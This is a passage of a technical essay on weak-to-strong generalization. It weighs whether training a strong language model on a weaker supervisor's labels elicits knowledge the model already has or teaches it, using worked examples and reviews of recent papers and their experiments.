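The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three. For the smaller language models, it did so even where the size of the supervisor's representation predicted that error poorly. The Qwen results somewhat overstate how well the measure predicts error, because Xue and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset and reported the best outcome, which can't be identified without correct labels. But even the worst settings gave a correlation of about 0.6. The supervisor's accuracy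 would be a harder baseline to beat than the size of its representation.

The strong model stayed the same within each setting, so the decodability of each task was constant and could not explain any of the differences between students. The experiments support including the supervisor in the prediction, but they don't test whether the measure predicts performance across tasks better than decodability does. The version without labels would have difficulty with such a test because it depends only on how the two models represent the texts. It would give the same score to two questions about the same product reviews, such as whether a review is favourable and whether it mentions the price.

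The full formula also accounts for how strongly a model represents a concept, which probe accuracy does not. If an activation has variance v and the penalty on large weights has strength λ, training multiplies what the model learns from that activation by v / (v + λ). A concept along a direction of very low variance can therefore be perfectly decodable but have little influence on the student.

Suppose a student has one activation, c, for whether an answer is correct and another, l, for whether it is long. Each can be positive or negative, and the two are unrelated. The supervisor is biased towards long answers. It is always right about answers that are correct and long or wrong and short, but right only 60% of the time about the rest, which makes it 80% accurate overall. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the best linear fit to the supervisor's labels is 0.6c + 0.4l. The table shows what the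 student learns with λ = 0.1 if the activation for length has a variance of 1.

| Variance of the correctness activation | What the student learns | Student accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55c + 0.36l | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.006c + 0.36l | 50% | 100% |

A probe trained on enough correct labels finds the concept in both cases, because length doesn't help predict those labels. The student trained on weak labels outperforms its supervisor in the first case, but in the second it classifies answers by length and does no better than guessing.

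The formula gives a gap of 0.26 in the first case and only 0.13 in the second, where the student fails. The variance in the second case is so low that the ceiling's predictions also stay close to zero, so the student has less to fall short of. A small gap indicates a good student only if the ceiling itself makes good predictions.

The probe's design also matters here. Mehri and Schütze's probe used only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most, so a concept along a direction with less variation would have scored badly. This may be one reason their measure predicted generalization so well, and an ordinary probe that uses every direction might predict it less well.

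## Whether weak labels elicit knowledge or teach it

Burns and colleagues argue for elicitation with an example about code. A model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. A weak supervisor therefore doesn't have to teach it to judge code, and only has to bring that knowledge out. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong model already represents the concept that the task depends on.
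2. The weak labels contain too little information to teach the student what it ends up knowing.
3. The student is nevertheless more accurate than its supervisor.
4. The labels must therefore have elicited knowledge that the student already had.

Students often outperform their supervisors, so the argument that weak labels elicit knowledge depends on whether the strong model already had the concept and whether the labels could have taught it. The argument also doesn't account for the possibility that a student may do better because of how it learns. For instance, it may filter out random label errors even if it had no prior knowledge of the concept.

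### What weak labels cannot teach

The case for elicitation is most convincing when a task depends on facts. Suppose a student trains on a small model's answers to science questions, then correctly answers a test question about the boiling point of ethanol that its supervisor gets wrong. If none of the training questions had any bearing on ethanol, the student must have learned that fact in pretraining. The labels at most taught the student to report whether an answer is correct.

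Results with very few labels support the same conclusion. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, prompting the largest students with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as finetuning them on thousands. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, although the instruction and the questions also help specify the task.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no supervisor. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which each is predictable from the rest, according to the pretrained model. It starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then picks one example at a time and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given all the other labelled examples. The search also corrects contradictions, such as labelling two different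 answers to the same maths problem correct. Wen and colleagues then finetuned the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
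| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the model was much better than people at this task before it was trained on it. The model produced these labels itself, so they can't have given it any outside information. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which the pretrained model serves as a prior that favours some sets of labels over others.

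Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the benchmark questions had appeared in the pretraining data of the Llama models they used. If they had, the method may have partly elicited memorized answers. But the method also worked for training a chat assistant on data that they say was certainly not in the model's pretraining corpus.

They also compared the model's own labels with correct labels to which they had added random mistakes until both sets were equally accurate. The model's own labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt, probably because copying mistakes the model would have made anyway does little harm. A weak supervisor's mistakes, by contrast, had done more harm than random ones.

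ICM shows that a pretrained model can contain nearly all the knowledge a task requires. But a student trained on thousands of weak labels may still learn part of the task from them, because that many labels can carry a lot of information. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are random, each label carries about 0.12 bits about the correct answer, so 10,000 labels carry about 1,200 bits. That would be ample for learning a simple rule that applies to every question. The premise that weak labels contain too little information therefore holds for facts that the training questions don't touch on, but not for every concept.

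### Students without pretraining

The gains of Burns and colleagues' frozen-weight students seem to favour elicitation because those students couldn't learn new features, but existing features need not reflect any knowledge of the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove that a large two-layer network can outperform a smaller one that supplies its labels, even when both have random bottom-layer weights and training adjusts only the top layer. The larger network benefits from its size and from stopping training early.

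These gains are limited because, in this setting, the student's error can't fall below about three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. A supervisor with an error of 0.1, for example, can't produce a student with an error below about 0.0075. The limit still applies if pretraining has shaped the features. It may not apply if the top layer is also pretrained, so that the student starts with answers of its own as well as useful features.

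*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as the amount of data grows, even if the supervisor's error doesn't shrink at all. Since the student's features are random, what it learns about the particular task has to come from the weak labels. Together, these labels can contain much more information than you would expect from the supervisor's accuracy.

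The student's features are fixed in these models, but *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its features from scratch. The paper uses artificial data modelled on images. Each example has three patches, two with signals about the right label and one with noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others hard, much as a dog's face may be easier to learn than its tail. An example can contain only easy signals, only hard ones, or both.

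The supervisor is a linear network that applies the same weights to each patch and adds up the results. It can learn the easy signals, but it does no better than guessing on examples that contain only hard ones. A hard signal can appear with a positive or a negative sign, so its contributions cancel out on average. The student has an extra layer and a nonlinear step, so it can recognise a hard signal with either sign. It starts from random weights and trains only on the supervisor's labels.

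With suitable amounts of data, the student nevertheless learns to classify nearly all examples correctly, including those with only hard signals. It learns the hard signal from examples that contain both signals, which the supervisor labels correctly by relying on the easy one. In the dog example, a supervisor that recognises only faces can label enough pictures showing both face and tail for the student to learn about tails. The student can then recognise a dog from behind, which its supervisor can't do.

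The weak labels clearly taught the student here, because it had no relevant knowledge before it saw them. They even taught it something the supervisor hadn't learned. This result depends on having enough examples with both signals and on when training stops. In the experiments with abundant data, students trained until they matched every weak label were about as inaccurate as their supervisor.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* responds to these results in an appendix. It accepts that weak-to-strong generalization is possible without pretraining under particular assumptions, but argues that pretraining is what makes it reliable in large language models. In its mathematical model, a randomly initialized student fails to learn a difficult enough concept, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions.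 Pretraining solves this by starting the student close to the right direction. In simulations, students that started with an alignment of 0.7 or more with that direction (where 1 is perfect) surpassed their supervisor, but students that started at 0.1 did not.

The reply is persuasive for language models, because a few thousand labels can't teach an untrained network to read English, and the earliest Pythia checkpoints did fail as students. But this doesn't establish that the strong model already had the concept. Pretraining might instead give a model general features, such as the meanings of words, from which it can quickly learn a concept it has never represented. The mathematical model can't show which of these happens, because it assumes that pretraining has already produced a direction close to the concept.

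### A proof that assumes latent knowledge

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the most explicit theoretical account of elicitation. They represent a prompt and its response as a list of d numbers, x, and the correct score as a sum over K tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

For each task, the score depends only on how far x extends in one direction, θ. Pretraining has given the strong model an s-dimensional subspace that contains θ, with s much smaller than d, but has not identified θ itself. The supervisor is a small network that specializes in one task and has already learned its θ almost exactly. Awano and Suzuki prove that if the strong model is trained on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores, many of its neurons will align with θ after about s^1.5 examples.

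Suppose d is 10,000 and s is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the student needs about 1,000 examples, while a learner that didn't know the subspace would need at least about 10,000. A random direction within the subspace typically has an alignment of about 0.1 with the right one, and training raises this to about 0.9. Prior knowledge of the subspace therefore greatly reduces the number of labels required, but the student still needs labels to find the right direction within it.

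The theorem assumes that the student already has latent knowledge of the task, which is what the elicitation argument is meant to establish. It assumes that the student's neurons for the task start out almost entirely within the right subspace, and that nearly all the training examples lie in it too. The proof shows that weak labels can make such knowledge usable, but whether language models have it for a given task is an empirical question.

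The theorem also doesn't show that the student learns the task better than its supervisor, because it guarantees alignment only up to roughly the supervisor's own. The student's advantage is that it largely keeps what it had already learned about the other tasks, provided it has enough neurons for them, whereas the supervisor has learned only one task. Burns and colleagues measured a different advantage.

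The term "elicitation" is debatable here. The student already had the subspace containing the direction, but it had to learn the direction itself from the labels. Whether the labels elicited the concept or taught it depends on whether having the right subspace is enough to count as knowing the concept.

### What students learn from their supervisors

A supervisor may also have knowledge that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for transfer of this knowledge to the student. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the original language tasks. They trained every student with every supervisor on each task, using Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, for a total of 180 runs. The average accuracies were as follows.

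| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels (ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor, the ceiling model or both got right | 89.2% |

These averages imply a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answered them correctly. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, which they attribute to elicitation. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

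The averages in the table imply that the ceiling model alone was right on about 10% of questions (89.2 − 79.2) and the supervisor alone on about 3% (89.2 − 86.3). Multiplying each share by the student's accuracy on those questions attributes about 7.2 percentage points of its overall accuracy to elicitation and 1.2 points to knowledge from the supervisor. So even on Goel and colleagues' own interpretation, elicitation accounts for about six times as many correct answers as knowledge from the supervisor.

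Both figures need some caution. A student can be right where its supervisor is wrong without having known the concept beforehand, as Oh and colleagues' student was. It can also be right where the ceiling model is wrong without learning anything from the supervisor, because two finetuning runs of the same model often disagree on some questions, and the student might have answered some of these correctly before training. Guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no questions. A suitable baseline would be the accuracy of a second ceiling model, trained on correct labels with a different random seed, on the questions the first got wrong. The paper's main text doesn't report this. If the second model also scored about 42%, there would be no sign of transfer.

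Goel and colleagues also found that students' accuracy rose more when their initial mistakes were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This is consistent with supervisors passing on knowledge, but a student that already agrees with its supervisor also has less to change, whatever the source of the improvement.

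### When training makes a concept easier to read

Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels raised probe accuracy from 72% to 78%, which is compatible with both views. The base model may already have stored the concept in a nonlinear form, as in the XOR example, and training may have made it linear. Or the model may have learned a new feature from the labels.

A nonlinear probe could test whether the base model already represented the concept. If the probe reached 78% with only a few correct labels, the model probably did. But with many labels, the probe can learn the concept from the labels. A low score also wouldn't rule out that the model stored the concept in a more complicated way.

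A better experiment would control what the model could have known. Researchers could invent a thousand plants and a rule that a plant is poisonous if it has either thorns or red berries, but not both. They would continue pretraining two copies of a model on descriptions of these plants, but only one copy's descriptions would include whether each plant is poisonous. They would then train both copies on the same weak labels for half of the plants, and probe them on the other half before and after this training.

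If weak labels only elicit knowledge, the probe's accuracy should rise only in the copy that was trained on material about the poison. If it rises equally in both copies, the labels taught the rule. If it rises more in the copy with prior knowledge, the difference would show how much that knowledge contributed, as would a difference in the number of labels each copy needs. Training further copies on the same text without the labels would show how much of the rise is due to the text alone.

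### A preference the model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. They told the model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model.

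This sense of salience differs from linear decodability. A model of this size can almost certainly detect whether a poem contains the word "sun", and a linear probe trained on correct labels could probably decode this easily. But nothing had led the model to associate the word with the quality of a poem.

The test had no weak supervisor, so it doesn't show that weak-to-strong training fails on such concepts. It might well succeed, because weak labels would supply the missing information. If a supervisor preferred the sun poem in 80% of pairs and its mistakes were random, a student could work out the preference and become nearly perfect. The labels would then have taught the student which poems to prefer, using its existing ability to recognise the word.

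A harder test would compare this preference with one that the model is unlikely to represent, such as preferring the poem whose letter count leaves the smaller remainder when divided by seven. The labels for both tasks should be equally accurate, with random mistakes. If students did much better on the sun poems, and a model trained on correct labels could learn both preferences, this would be good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization depends on what the student already represents.
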